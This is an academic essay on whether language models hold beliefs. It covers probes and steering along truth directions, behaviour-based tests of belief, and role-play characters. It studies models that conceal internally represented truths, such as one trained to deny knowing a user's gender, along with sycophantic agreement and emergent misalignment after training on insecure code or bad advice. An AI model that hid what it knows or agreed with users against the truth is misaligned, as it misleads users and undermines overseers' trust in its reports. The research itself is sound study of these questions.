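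Another of Lackey's examples closely resembles the test case. Suppose nearly all scientists come to believe the opposite of what Dr N. found, and assert it in lectures and publications. Lackey argues that the community then believes the opposite too, which undermines its claim to know Dr N.'s result. Povich replies that the published result may instead undermine the community's belief, since a reliable search of its own literature would have led to a different conclusion. Even if he is right, the paper doesn't guide anyone until a person or an automated system looks it up.

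### What would count as an operative member

To apply Tuomela's or Lackey's account to a model, we need to know which of its parts are operative members. A network has no board of directors. Animal groups, such as packs of dogs, don't have one either, and Ball suggests that we could identify their important members by how much they influence what the group does. Influence comes in degrees, so this wouldn't sharply separate operative members from the rest.

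Nagel raises the possibility that software could be an operative member. She thinks Google knows where she had dinner at a conference, because she used its services to find the restaurant, get there and get back. Probably no employee knows this, but Google's later dealings with her have changed as a result. One way to fit this into Lackey's account is to count a system such as Google Maps as a member.

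In a language model, the most likely candidate for an operative part is a feature that shapes the answer. The truth-tracking feature is therefore operative in variants (b) and (c) of the test case, but not in (a), where it does not affect the answer.

However, a feature resembles an operative member only if its influence depends on the facts at issue. A component that always pushes the answer towards YES has influence, but it doesn't represent a view about the question.

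A feature can also be operative for one task and not for another, just as a director can have a vote on one committee and none on another. The model that Cooney and colleagues trained to deny knowing a user's gender still used feminine adjectives in its French translation. Whatever represented the user's gender clearly shaped the translation, even if it played no part in the denial.

### The verdicts

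The table shows what each account implies if we treat a model's features as group members and their signals as the members' beliefs. "The truth" means the model believes (or, on Bird's account, knows) that the statement it asserts is false, and "the falsehood" means it believes the statement is true.

| Account | (a) Feature has no effect | (b) Feature is outweighed | (c) Feature guides concealment |
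|---|---|---|---|
| Summative | depends on the count | depends on the count | depends on the count |
| Joint commitment or acceptance | the falsehood | the falsehood | the falsehood |
| Functional | not the truth, unless the feature guides other behaviour | whichever the model relies on more generally | the truth |
| Lackey's | not the truth, unless enough operative features also track it | the truth, if enough operative features agree | the truth, if enough operative features agree |
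| Bird's (knowledge) | the truth, if other parts could use it | the truth | the truth |

The summative account can't distinguish the variants because it leaves out the effects of the members' opinions. It also needs a definite number of members, but the number of components for or against a statement depends on how we divide the network.

Joint acceptance gives the same result throughout because its closest counterpart in a model is the position the model presents to the user. This result is least plausible in variant (c), for the reason Lackey gives about Philip Morris. On Gilbert's theory, the model that hid the user's gender would sincerely believe that it had no information about the user's gender. Its use of feminine adjectives would breach its commitment to that position, but wouldn't show that it believed anything else.

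On the functional account, one answer usually doesn't settle variant (b). Suppose a model agrees with a user that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. If it then leaves the wall off a list of things an astronaut could photograph from there, this suggests it believes the truth and was just being agreeable. If it includes the wall, the user's claim may have changed what it believes. A model that answers YES to everything and relies on none of its answers may have no belief either way.

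Lackey's first condition has the same counting problem as the summative account, but only for features that influence the answer. Her second condition is hard to apply. Luo and colleagues found that a probe's output sometimes depends on the question and sometimes only on the text of the answer. These are different sources of information, but they are incoherent in Lackey's sense only if they amount to reasons that contradict each other.

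Bird's account is the easiest for a model to satisfy. The worked examples that corrected Qwen3-0.6B's habit of answering YES look like the kind of suitable setting Hiller and Randall have in mind, since they helped the model use information it already had. But it is doubtful whether a model meets Bird's condition of having mechanisms that promote truth. Scientists use peer review to catch errors, whereas pretraining rewards accurate prediction of text and makes features track the truth only where that improves prediction.

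Pettigrew doubts that we need a single account of group belief. If a company lied, a fine might be appropriate when most of the board knew the truth, because shareholders would put pressure on the board. If the company's procedures had produced the belief, changing them might make more sense. People also have different reasons for asking what a model believes. A developer who wants to repair the model's answers needs to know whether any usable feature tracks the truth, while someone about to let it run a laboratory needs to know which information will guide its actions.

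### Which account transfers best

The table depends on treating features as members, and Gilbert's and Lackey's theories give us little reason to do so. Gilbert's members openly express their willingness, owe one another something as a result, and can complain when someone departs from the group's view, none of which features do. Lackey's members have their own beliefs, based on reasons, while a feature may only carry information, like the magnets in Dretske's bacteria. Taken literally, her account implies that a model whose parts have no beliefs believes nothing in any of the three variants, and we would reach that conclusion from the choice of theory alone, without examining the model.

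Gilbert and Pilchman warn against assuming that a concept of belief developed for individual people also fits groups. For instance, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen defined belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, which would rule out group belief because groups don't have feelings. Likewise, a theory developed for groups may not fit neural networks.

The functional account applies best to a language model because its conditions concern the whole system and don't require the parts to have minds. The system must have representations and goals and act on them, but it could be made of people, circuits or both. List suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence, one that runs on social rather than electronic hardware.

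List mainly asks whether companies and AI systems can be responsible for what they do, so he doesn't discuss truth-tracking features. He mentions that both kinds of system combine information from different sources, but leaves the details to others. He also notes that people make up a group agent, whereas they usually only design and operate an AI system. A company's beliefs therefore depend on its members' attitudes in a way that a model's beliefs don't depend on anyone's.

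The theory of judgment aggregation gives another reason not to infer a model's belief from a single feature. List explains that a rational group's view on a question generally can't depend only on its members' views on that question. Their views on related questions matter too, as in the court that votes on its premises. If models work similarly, a feature that marks a statement as false wouldn't settle whether the model believes the statement, even if the feature affected the model's answer.

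The functional account also requires goals, which are harder to find in a language model than in a company that plainly wants to make money. This matters most in variant (c), where the conclusion assumes that the model is trying to conceal something. A model can also turn its internal verdict into a false answer by mistake, as one of Villuri and colleagues' models probably did when it attached its verdicts to the wrong letters.

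## Tests for whether an internal state is a belief or knowledge

On the functional account, a system believes a claim if it represents the claim as true and acts on that representation. Researchers can test whether a particular internal state in a language model functions as a belief. They can also test whether the model behaves as if it had the belief, without examining its internal states. These two approaches can give different results in the test case.

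### Four standards for an internal state

Herrmann and Levinstein think there is more reason to look inside a language model than inside a person. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. Researchers can also read and change every number in a model's internal state, which nobody can do with a brain. They propose four standards for calling such a state belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

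Accuracy means that what a probe reads from the state is mostly true, at least on questions the model ought to be able to answer. We attribute beliefs partly to explain success, and true beliefs explain success better than false ones. The standard also resembles the philosopher Donald Davidson's principle of charity, which holds that we can't interpret a speaker without assuming that most of what they believe is true. To interpret an unknown language, we would start with remarks about simple things, such as the rain. But accuracy alone is too weak a standard, because the early probes that failed on negated sentences were accurate on plain ones.

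Coherence requires the state to treat related statements consistently. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should do the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup". It should also apply to combined statements, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Otherwise, what the model seems to believe would depend on the wording. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer can't be confident that it is even and also confident that it is odd. The test shouldn't require perfect coherence, since people don't have it either. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' probabilities were rarely exactly coherent but generally needed only modest adjustments to become so. Coherence isn't enough by itself,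 because a state that tracked what most Westerners believe would be about as coherent as one that tracked the truth.

Uniformity means that the same representation, read in the same way, works across subjects. This standard is partly practical, because a probe fitted to sentences about cities can reveal what a model believes about medicine only if the same representation works for both. A model that marked truth in one direction for cities and in the opposite direction for plants would fail, although it would in some sense track the truth about both. Uniformity can't be enough by itself, because a detector for the word "not" would pass easily.

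The use standard requires the model to rely on the state as one relies on a belief. Suppose someone going out in the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers edit the model's state so that it marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, the model should stop recommending the umbrella. Influence on the output isn't sufficient, because a component could push every answer towards YES without tracking anything. Use is the hardest standard to test, because we don't know what a model is trying to do. True beliefs help both honest speakers and deceivers, but lead them to say different things.

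### Steering along a truth direction

The usual test for use is steering. Researchers take the truth direction d that a probe has found and add a multiple of it to the model's state while the model runs:

new state = old state + α × d

Adding α times the probe's direction d to the model's activations raises the probe's truth score for a statement if α is positive and lowers it if α is negative. If the model's output changes to match, and an equally large push in a random direction doesn't have the same effect, the model probably uses information represented along d.

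Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used steering to make models more truthful. They fitted a probe to every attention head of LLaMA-7B, using questions about common misconceptions. Many heads contained no usable signal, but the best probe was right 83% of the time. They then pushed the most informative heads in the truthful direction at every token of the model's answers. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, this raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%. Because a model can avoid falsehoods by replying "I have no comment", they also measured how informative the answers were, and found that making the model more truthful made it somewhat less helpful.

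Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), tried to reverse a model's verdict on individual statements. They showed the model two labelled examples about Spanish vocabulary, followed by a new statement for it to label TRUE or FALSE. For false statements, they measured the effect of steering as

(steered false − ordinary false) ÷ (ordinary true − ordinary false)

where each term is the average probability of TRUE minus the average probability of FALSE. If the average is −0.5 for false statements and 0.5 for true ones, and steering raises the false ones to 0.3, the effect is 0.8. An effect of 1 means that the model accepts false statements as confidently as it normally accepts true ones.

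They took one direction from sentences about cities and their negations, by drawing a line from the average state of the false sentences to the average state of the true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, steering along this direction had an effect of 0.85 for making the model treat false Spanish statements as true, and 0.97 for the reverse. An ordinary probe fitted to the same sentences classified the Spanish statements about as well, but steering along its direction had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52. So two probes can classify statements about equally well even when the model relies much more on one probe's direction than on the other's.

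Another of their results makes it less clear that the model was relying on truth. They fitted a direction to separate likely text from unlikely text. Likelihood is a poor guide to truth on many subjects, yet steering along this direction still had effects of 0.70 and 0.54. In the Spanish test, the true statements also tended to be more probable, so likelihood may account for part of the effect.

Since then, results have varied widely. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), steering at the layer and strength that worked best for each model switched the True or False label in almost every case for all models except Qwen. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a smaller effect. Steering Qwen2-7B from one extreme to the other changed its results on 617 questions by 9.1 percentage points, compared with less than one point for random directions.

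*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compared broad and narrow truth directions in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For each of 1,024 factual questions, it measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along directions specific to one domain raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while steering along the direction that worked for every domain lowered it by about 7%. The most uniform direction therefore did worse on use than most of the narrow ones, which makes it harder to identify a single belief-like state. The general direction also had to cover sycophancy, which may have made it less suitable for factual questions, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even worse. The directions that raised the ratio did so mostly where the model already favoured the correct answer, and made almost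 no difference where it favoured the wrong one.

A direction can also be easy to read and have no measurable effect on behaviour. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a probe recovered the truth perfectly, but small pushes along its direction produced no orderly change in behaviour. One of the models never told the truth even before steering, so its trials could have detected only an improvement. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) examined 25 prompts on which the model Minerva-7B suppressed a truth that was present internally. Deleting the probe's direction restored the truth on none of them, while deleting the direction of the false token restored it on 11. The probe's direction was therefore not what suppressed the truth, although it could still have been supporting the true answer too weakly to change the output.

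The effect of steering can also depend on the conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes steering a model along a direction that made it more likely to answer yes when nothing came before the question. With a conversation about chakras in the context, steering along the same direction made the model less likely to answer yes to questions about chakras.

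In the newest steering result, from November 2026, Laubrock tested negated statements on two models, Apertus and OLMo 2, before and after the stage of training in which they learn to imitate example dialogues. After this stage, pushing along the truth direction moved the answers more than pushing along the control directions did, by a factor of about 1.4 in the odds for Apertus and 2.9 for OLMo 2. Before it, the push had no reliable effect. This fits the idea that the models already had the feature and learned to use it during this stage, but Laubrock calls the result a consistency check, not an independent test. After this stage, the truth direction coincided with the direction of the model's decision, so pushing along it might just push the model towards saying "True". The test was also insensitive before this stage, when even the direction that should have changed the answer beat only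 some of the controls.

### States that carry information without being beliefs

Pushing a model towards saying "True" is different from making it believe something. The umbrella example is a better test of belief because the edit concerns one statement, while its effect should appear in the answer to a different question. In 1978, the philosopher Stephen Stich used a similar idea to distinguish beliefs from "subdoxastic" states, which are below the level of belief.

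Stich's main example was grammar. English speakers can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, and many linguists explain this by rules that speakers have stored but can't state. Suppose your language system contains a certain rule, and you believe that if this rule is correct, Noam Chomsky is badly wrong about language. If you also believed the rule, you would probably conclude that Chomsky is wrong. But you won't draw that conclusion from a rule that is only stored, because you can't combine it with your other beliefs when you reason. Stich called such states inferentially isolated, because they contribute to a few specific judgments but not to general reasoning. People also have no conscious access to them.

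*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) similarly required that a model's belief be able to combine with goals and other information. It tested whether changing one belief also changes the beliefs that follow from it, while leaving unrelated ones unchanged.

One result suggests that the truth-tracking feature in Qwen3-0.6B, the model that answered YES to every logic question, is fairly isolated. Villuri and colleagues also negated the question, which made YES the right answer for broken conclusions. This time the model answered NO in 40 cases, but 32 of those answers were wrong because the conclusions were broken. Apparently, some signal that the conclusions were bad affected the answer without being combined with the negation in the question. A person who believed that a conclusion didn't follow could easily have answered either question.

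The isolation isn't permanent, since adding four worked examples to the prompt made most of the model's answers correct. Other features may be better connected, such as whatever feature was behind the French adjectives in Cooney and colleagues' model.

A direct test would be to steer a model's internal state for "this cake contains peanuts" from true to false, then ask whether a friend with a peanut allergy can eat the cake. If only the answer to "Does the cake contain peanuts?" changed, the state would look subdoxastic rather than like a belief. Marks and Tegmark, like Laubrock, measured only the model's verdict on the steered statement, so their experiments don't show whether steering also changes what the model infers from it.

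### Whether a part can believe anything

The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker would object to asking whether a feature believes anything. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), they criticised colleagues for writing that the brain knows, decides or believes. They called this the mereological fallacy, the mistake of crediting a part with something that only the whole can do, like saying that an aeroplane's engine flies. Their argument is about what the words mean. We say that a creature believes something because of how it acts and what it says, and neither a brain nor an attention head acts or speaks.

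Daniel Dennett argued that scientists use words like "know" and "believe" in a weaker sense for parts that do some of what a believer does, and that this has helped to explain how the whole works. Even if he is right, saying that a feature "knows" the truth in this weaker sense doesn't show that anything knows it in the ordinary sense.

The objection doesn't apply to Herrmann and Levinstein's proposal, because they would attribute the belief to the model and treat the internal state as the way the model holds it. But the objection does rule out a quick solution to the test case, that one part of the model literally believes the truth while another part literally believes the falsehood. It also gives a reason to examine what the whole model does.

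### Belief as a way of predicting behaviour

According to interpretationism, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. Dennett called this way of predicting actions the intentional stance, and it does not require finding the belief inside the system. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents can have beliefs under almost every theory it considers, including this one. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) is more cautious, because a change of context can easily change what a model seems to believe, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

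Smolin and Wilder based an experiment on interpretationism in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026). They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's details and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly the werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was the werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

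The researchers asked about each case in 16 ways. Three prompts asked how likely the event was, as a number, as one of five ranges, or on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of these specified when the model should act, in three formats that should lead to the same choices. For example, a bet might win r points if the patient has the disease and lose one point otherwise. If p is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when

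p × r > (1 − p) × 1, which means p > 1 ÷ (r + 1)

So a bet that wins 4 points calls for the same decision as an instruction to screen anyone whose risk is at least 20%, or an instruction to treat missing a case as four times as bad as screening a healthy person.

Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. This is the model's supposed degree of belief. For each decision, they fitted

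log-odds of acting = a + b × (log-odds of z)

with b greater than zero, so that a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. The restriction matters because a single number could encode any pattern of answers if the rule for decoding it were complicated enough. The values of a and b can differ between prompts but not between cases.

To test the idea, they estimated z for new cases from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then estimated z from the decisions to predict the likelihood answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, which works like an AUROC but also applies to answers with more than two values. Concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable models and much lower for the weaker ones. For the best models, predictions remained accurate for a domain and a format that they had left out when fitting the formula. Adding a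 second hidden number didn't improve the predictions. A capable model's stated probability was also a good measure of z, and it alone gave more than 90% of the predictive power of all the answers together.

The relation between belief and action was often less orderly in weaker models. For example, many needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such models may still have something like degrees of belief without holding them as probabilities they can apply consistently.

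Another experiment tested how beliefs change during reasoning. Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each wrote five passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, and gave a probability five times after each passage. About half the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from which passage it had written. Answers given after one passage still helped to predict decisions made after another, though usually less well than answers given after the same passage. So the models seem to have part of their opinion before they reason about a case and to form the rest as they reason.

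These results show that the idea of "belief" helps predict how capable models behave in one kind of task, answering an uncertain yes-or-no question. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. The method also can't detect a feature that never affects the answers, because it infers z from the answers alone.

### Where the tests disagree

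The table gives the likely result of each approach. "The truth" again means a belief that the asserted statement is false.

| Case | Four internal standards | Prediction from behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Model that always answers YES | good accuracy, some coherence and uniformity, use untested | no belief about validity |
| (a) Feature has no effect | fails on use, at least for this answer | the falsehood, or no belief |
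| (b) Feature is outweighed | the truth, if the feature meets the other standards | whichever explains more of the model's answers |
| (c) Feature guides concealment | the truth, if the feature meets the other standards | the truth, if some questions give no reason to conceal it |

Qwen3-0.6B does well on accuracy, since the probe classified 90% of the conclusions correctly. There is some evidence of coherence, because the probe almost perfectly separated valid conclusions from their direct negations, but a probe that never saw the premises did nearly as well. The signal carried over to new logical structures, but nobody has shown that the same direction works outside logic. Villuri and colleagues didn't steer the model, so whether it uses the feature remains untested.

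The model's behaviour provides clearer evidence. Smolin and Wilder's formula can accommodate a biased model, because *a* can take a different value for each prompt. But if a model never varies its answer, *z* has nothing to explain, because "it says YES" predicts every answer. An interpretationist could count the margins as behaviour, since they do vary with validity. Even then, if the model believed that a conclusion was broken, it should have become more inclined to say YES to the negated question, and its few NO answers go in the opposite direction.

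In variant (a), the approaches mostly agree that the model doesn't believe the truth. They may disagree if the model ignores a feature in one answer but relies on it in others, because that feature could still meet the standard of use overall.

The internal tests and interpretationism can disagree sharply in variant (b). Suppose a feature marks a user's claim as false and meets all four standards, but the user's opinion overrides it whenever the claim comes up. The internal tests support the view that the model believes the claim is false. But if researchers ran 16 prompts in that conversation, every answer might fit a belief that it is true. The interpretationist can ask for more evidence, because the definition covers everything the model would do. A feature with real influence should affect some of that behaviour, though a finite set of prompts may miss the effect.

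Variant (c) makes the choice of prompts even more important. A model that hid the truth in every answer would look like one that believed the falsehood. To detect this, researchers need questions that give the model no reason to hide anything, as with the French translation. Internal tests are most useful when researchers cannot be sure they have asked such a question.

### What knowledge requires beyond belief

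*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) rejects a quick argument that chatbots have beliefs. The argument is that chatbots know that Paris is the capital of France, and knowing something implies believing it. The paper finds this too quick because we can learn about the world from a dictionary, or about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, even though neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything.

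Villuri and colleagues' definition of "know" doesn't make this distinction. They say a model knows whether a conclusion is valid to the degree that an observer can predict its validity from a weighted sum of the model's internal state. This definition is precise and suits their experiment, but the same idea would imply that snow knows which animals have crossed it, because an observer can tell from the tracks.

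For knowledge in the philosopher's sense, the state would first have to be a belief, unless Radford was right that his quiz contestant had knowledge without belief. Hofweber and colleagues add a condition that none of the four standards includes, which is that a state is a belief only if being false makes it defective. If you believe that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't, your belief is defective, but there is nothing wrong with imagining it. Pretraining selects internal states for how well they help to predict text, so a false state that predicted text better would not be defective. On this argument, a model that has only been pretrained has no beliefs, however accurate its internal states are. Later training could change the function of some states and so turn them into beliefs, but only if it really rewards truth, and training on ratings from people who prefer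 agreement may teach something else.

A belief must also be true and well supported to be knowledge. A ranking score such as Qwen3-0.6B's 0.96 doesn't establish this for any particular conclusion, because it only compares conclusions with one another. Calling a single conclusion valid requires a cut-off, and the probe in this experiment learned its cut-off from the researchers' labels. The model's own cut-off led it to answer YES every time.

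Whether a correct verdict counts as knowledge also depends on what supports it. When the model hadn't read the premises, a probe could still detect many conclusions that didn't follow from them, because they sounded implausible. A student who rejected a conclusion for that reason would often be right, but wouldn't know that it didn't follow. Correct verdicts on conclusions that used the same words with the roles swapped are better candidates for knowledge, since the probe could barely detect those errors unless the model had read the premises. A reliabilist might accept this dependence on the premises as the right kind of support, if the model had a belief for it to support.

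## Whether beliefs belong to the network, the conversation or the character

Whether "the model" believes something can depend on whether we mean the network, the conversation or the character. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her sister lives in Lima, then opens a new conversation with it and asks where her sister lives. Unless the chatbot keeps a memory between conversations, it can't answer. The same trained network runs in both conversations, but only the first contains the information. If the user goes back to the first conversation and asks the chatbot to play Aristotle, it will speak as someone who has never heard of Lima, even though the conversation still contains the information.

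The test case also depends on whether beliefs belong to the network, the conversation or the character, because it compares a feature of the network with a statement that may belong to a character.

### The network

The trained network contains the truth-tracking feature, so it is the obvious candidate for holding the beliefs. Shanahan thinks it is reasonable to say that the network encodes knowledge but misleading to say that it has beliefs. He ties belief to behaviour, and the network by itself is only a mathematical function, which does nothing until a chatbot program repeatedly samples tokens from it and takes turns with a user.

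In 2025, the philosopher David Chalmers asked what people are talking to when they talk to a chatbot, and he too rejected the network as the answer. Beckmann and Butlin summarise his reasons in *Where is the Mind?* (2026). As a function, the network is abstract and might never run on any computer. It doesn't change during a conversation, whereas the thing we talk to can learn where someone's sister lives. It also behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent set of beliefs would describe it.

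This incoherence follows from what pretraining rewards. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post on the AI company Anthropic's research blog, gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. To continue the story well, a network has to represent what David knows and Linda doesn't. We wouldn't attribute either character's beliefs to the network just because it can write both parts.

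The computer that runs the network is no better a candidate for what holds the beliefs, because a company may process one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip may handle many conversations at once.

### One conversation

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers concludes that we talk to a virtual entity that belongs to one conversation and its memory. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares this entity to an online shopping cart, which is real and keeps track of what you put in it, even though several computers around the world may store parts of it.

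Chalmers attributes only "quasi-beliefs" to this entity. A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, whether or not it really believes anything. This standard is low, and Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers as calling quasi-beliefs "cheap", with a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner as an example.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything in a conversation lasts long enough to believe something. The network runs once for each token. He argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one run to the next, which would make the lasting conversation partner an illusion.

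Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention connects the runs much more richly. Each attention head stores information about every token it has processed, and later tokens draw on it. By the 101st token, Llama 3 70B has 64,000 links to earlier tokens (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 tokens), each carrying 128 numbers. Some of this information resembles an intention. Asked for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." A feature for "rabbit" was active before Claude began the second line, and attention carried it forward until Claude wrote the word.

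The example also matters when a service switches to a different network mid-conversation. Chalmers counts the whole thread as one entity, because the new network continues from the existing transcript. But if the switch came after "His hunger", the new network would receive those two words without the plan to end on "rabbit", and might finish the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin therefore think a new mind, if there are any minds here, begins when the network changes. Moving the same network to another computer is less disruptive, because the network rebuilds almost exactly the same internal states from the transcript.

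If beliefs belong to conversations, some common evidence about what a model "really" believes becomes weaker. A chatbot that agrees with a user's myth may give the correct answer in a fresh conversation. This would show that the network can produce the truth, but on this view the two conversations have separate beliefs, and the first may have come to believe the myth. Evidence from the model's internal states also has to come from the conversation whose beliefs are in question.

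### The character

Marks and colleagues compare the network to an author and the assistant to one of the author's characters. Pretraining teaches the network to portray many characters, and later training refines one of them, the helpful assistant that users talk to. Marks and colleagues consider it sensible to attribute beliefs to this character, as we do with Linda and David, but risky to attribute them to the network.

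Marks and colleagues cite some odd effects of training as evidence. A model trained to write insecure code may also start saying that it wants to harm people. They think this happens because training favours the kind of character who would write such code, and that character is often malicious. If the training prompts ask for insecure code, the model is only doing what it was asked, and the wider change doesn't appear.

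Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role Play with Large Language Models*, propose describing chatbots in terms of role play. This lets us use ordinary psychological words, even for apparent deception, without implying that the model has human characteristics it lacks. In *Simulacra as conscious exotica* (2024), Shanahan discusses models that play a range of characters at once. A few lines into a mystery, for instance, the narrator could still turn out to be the detective or the murderer, so there may not yet be an answer to what the character believes.

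In *Fictionalism about Personas*, Dung and Thormann (2026) complain that researchers use role-play vocabulary in different and possibly contradictory ways, and they distinguish three. Realists think that the model has the character's mental states, simulationists think that it simulates the character, and fictionalists think that the character is a fiction the model produces. Dung and Thormann defend fictionalism. On this view, the assistant believes that Paris is in France only in the sense that Hamlet believes his uncle is a murderer, and nothing actually holds the belief. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) disagree with Birch and argue that such characters could plausibly have minds.

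Beckmann and Butlin think that a few characters, including the default assistant, are more stable than ordinary roles and have an identifiable basis in the network. In one study they discuss, researchers had models play 275 roles, from "analyst" to "ghost", and recorded the average internal state for each. In Gemma 2 27B, four directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. The most important direction separated roles like the assistant's from the rest.

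Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation that had gradually led it to present itself as conscious. When they asked who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times. They then edited the stored states from its earlier replies, pushing them towards the assistant character, but left the transcript unchanged. It then called itself a language model all ten times. The character therefore seems to persist partly through internal states, as well as the text. They call the result preliminary.

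If a stable character is the believer, a conversation like this one contains two believers in succession. This seems strange, because the later character has access to everything from before the change. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed radically after an iron rod went through his head. People generally think he remained the same person. Alternatively, each character could be a single believer across all its conversations. The assistant could then hold contradictory beliefs at once, because two users had told it different things. Beckmann and Butlin leave open which of these views is right, and whether either is better than treating each conversation as a believer.

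### An experiment with historical characters

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether a language model can voice a character's mistaken opinions without sharing them, much as an author can. They chose ten historical people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five types of character, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each of the 15, they collected 120 false statements that the character would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

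They used four methods to make Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Qwen 3 8B speak as these characters:

- Prompting: an instruction described the character's identity, period, style and knowledge.
- Examples in context: the prompt contained up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, without naming the character.
- Fine-tuning: the researchers trained the model further on 300 answers in the character's voice.
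- Character training: they wrote a short description of the character's voice and worldview, trained the model to prefer answers that fitted it, and then trained it on the character's reflections about itself.

For comparison, they trained models on bad medical advice, which can make a model malicious on unrelated subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect was fairly mild in the larger model, where 6% of answers to open-ended questions counted as misaligned.

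The imitation mostly worked. When asked about its name, birthplace and so on, the larger model answered in character every time after prompting, 98% of the time after fine-tuning, but only half the time with 32 examples in context.

The researchers then used a probe to see whether the falsehoods had come to look true inside the model. Raw probe scores are hard to compare between models, so they converted them to a common scale:

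calibrated score = (statement's score − average for false statements) ÷ (average for true statements − average for false statements)

On this scale, 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones. If those averages are −2 and 3, a statement with a raw score of −1 gets 0.2. The researchers refitted the probe after each kind of training, because training can rotate the truth direction. They then measured how far the falsehoods had moved towards 1.

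They also tested how committed the models were to the falsehoods. In one test, they made a model assert a falsehood and then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, they followed the falsehood with a question whose answer depended on it. After a claim about the aether, such a question might be whether light can cross completely empty space. These are the results for the larger model:

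| Training | Shift towards true | Defended the falsehood | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Misalignment training | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

In the smaller model, the shifts were 0.04, 0.09 and 0.15. Models defended the characters' falsehoods even less often after prompting or in-context examples than after fine-tuning. Prompting and examples lowered the probe's scores for all kinds of statements, though less for the falsehoods the character would have accepted.

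The fine-tuned models could evidently speak as a character without holding firmly to the character's opinions. They defended 65% of the true statements that the character would have accepted, but only 14% of the falsehoods. They often withdrew a falsehood while staying in character, so "Darwin" could give up the aether and go on talking as Darwin. They defended falsehoods more often when the probe scored them higher, from about 7% of those one standard deviation below the average to 27% of those one above it.

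Character training changed behaviour much more than it changed the probe's readings. The larger model defended the characters' falsehoods slightly more often than the misaligned model defended its own, but its probe readings shifted less than half as much, by 0.12. The two shifts aren't exactly comparable, because the 0.12 was measured at layer 30 and subtracts the change in readings for falsehoods the character would have rejected. At layer 56, where the researchers measured the misaligned model, the corresponding figure is 0.20. Character training also made the model 37.5 percentage points more likely than the original model to deny modern facts that the character wouldn't have accepted.

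The misaligned model's shift of 0.28 is for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible for them, but its behavioural rates cover many other subjects, so the two aren't directly comparable. The model also defended falsehoods on neutral subjects at high rates, although their probe scores had moved by only about 0.01. It seems to have become generally stubborn, so its readiness to defend a claim is weak evidence that it believed the claim. The amount of training doesn't explain the difference from role play. With 7,049 training examples each, a model fine-tuned to speak as Ada Lovelace shifted by 0.17 and defended 3% of the falsehoods, while a misaligned model shifted by 0.44 and defended 46%.

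Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" only as shorthand for what the probe and the behavioural tests measure. They warn that the probe may respond to how likely or coherent a statement is instead of whether the model believes it, and obsolete theories often sound plausible. After fine-tuning, the characters' falsehoods scored 0.43 on average in the larger model, which is closer to the middle of the scale than to the false region. True statements that the characters would have accepted scored 0.86. Because the shift was small, most of the falsehoods' score was there before the role play began, so they don't all clearly fit the test case.

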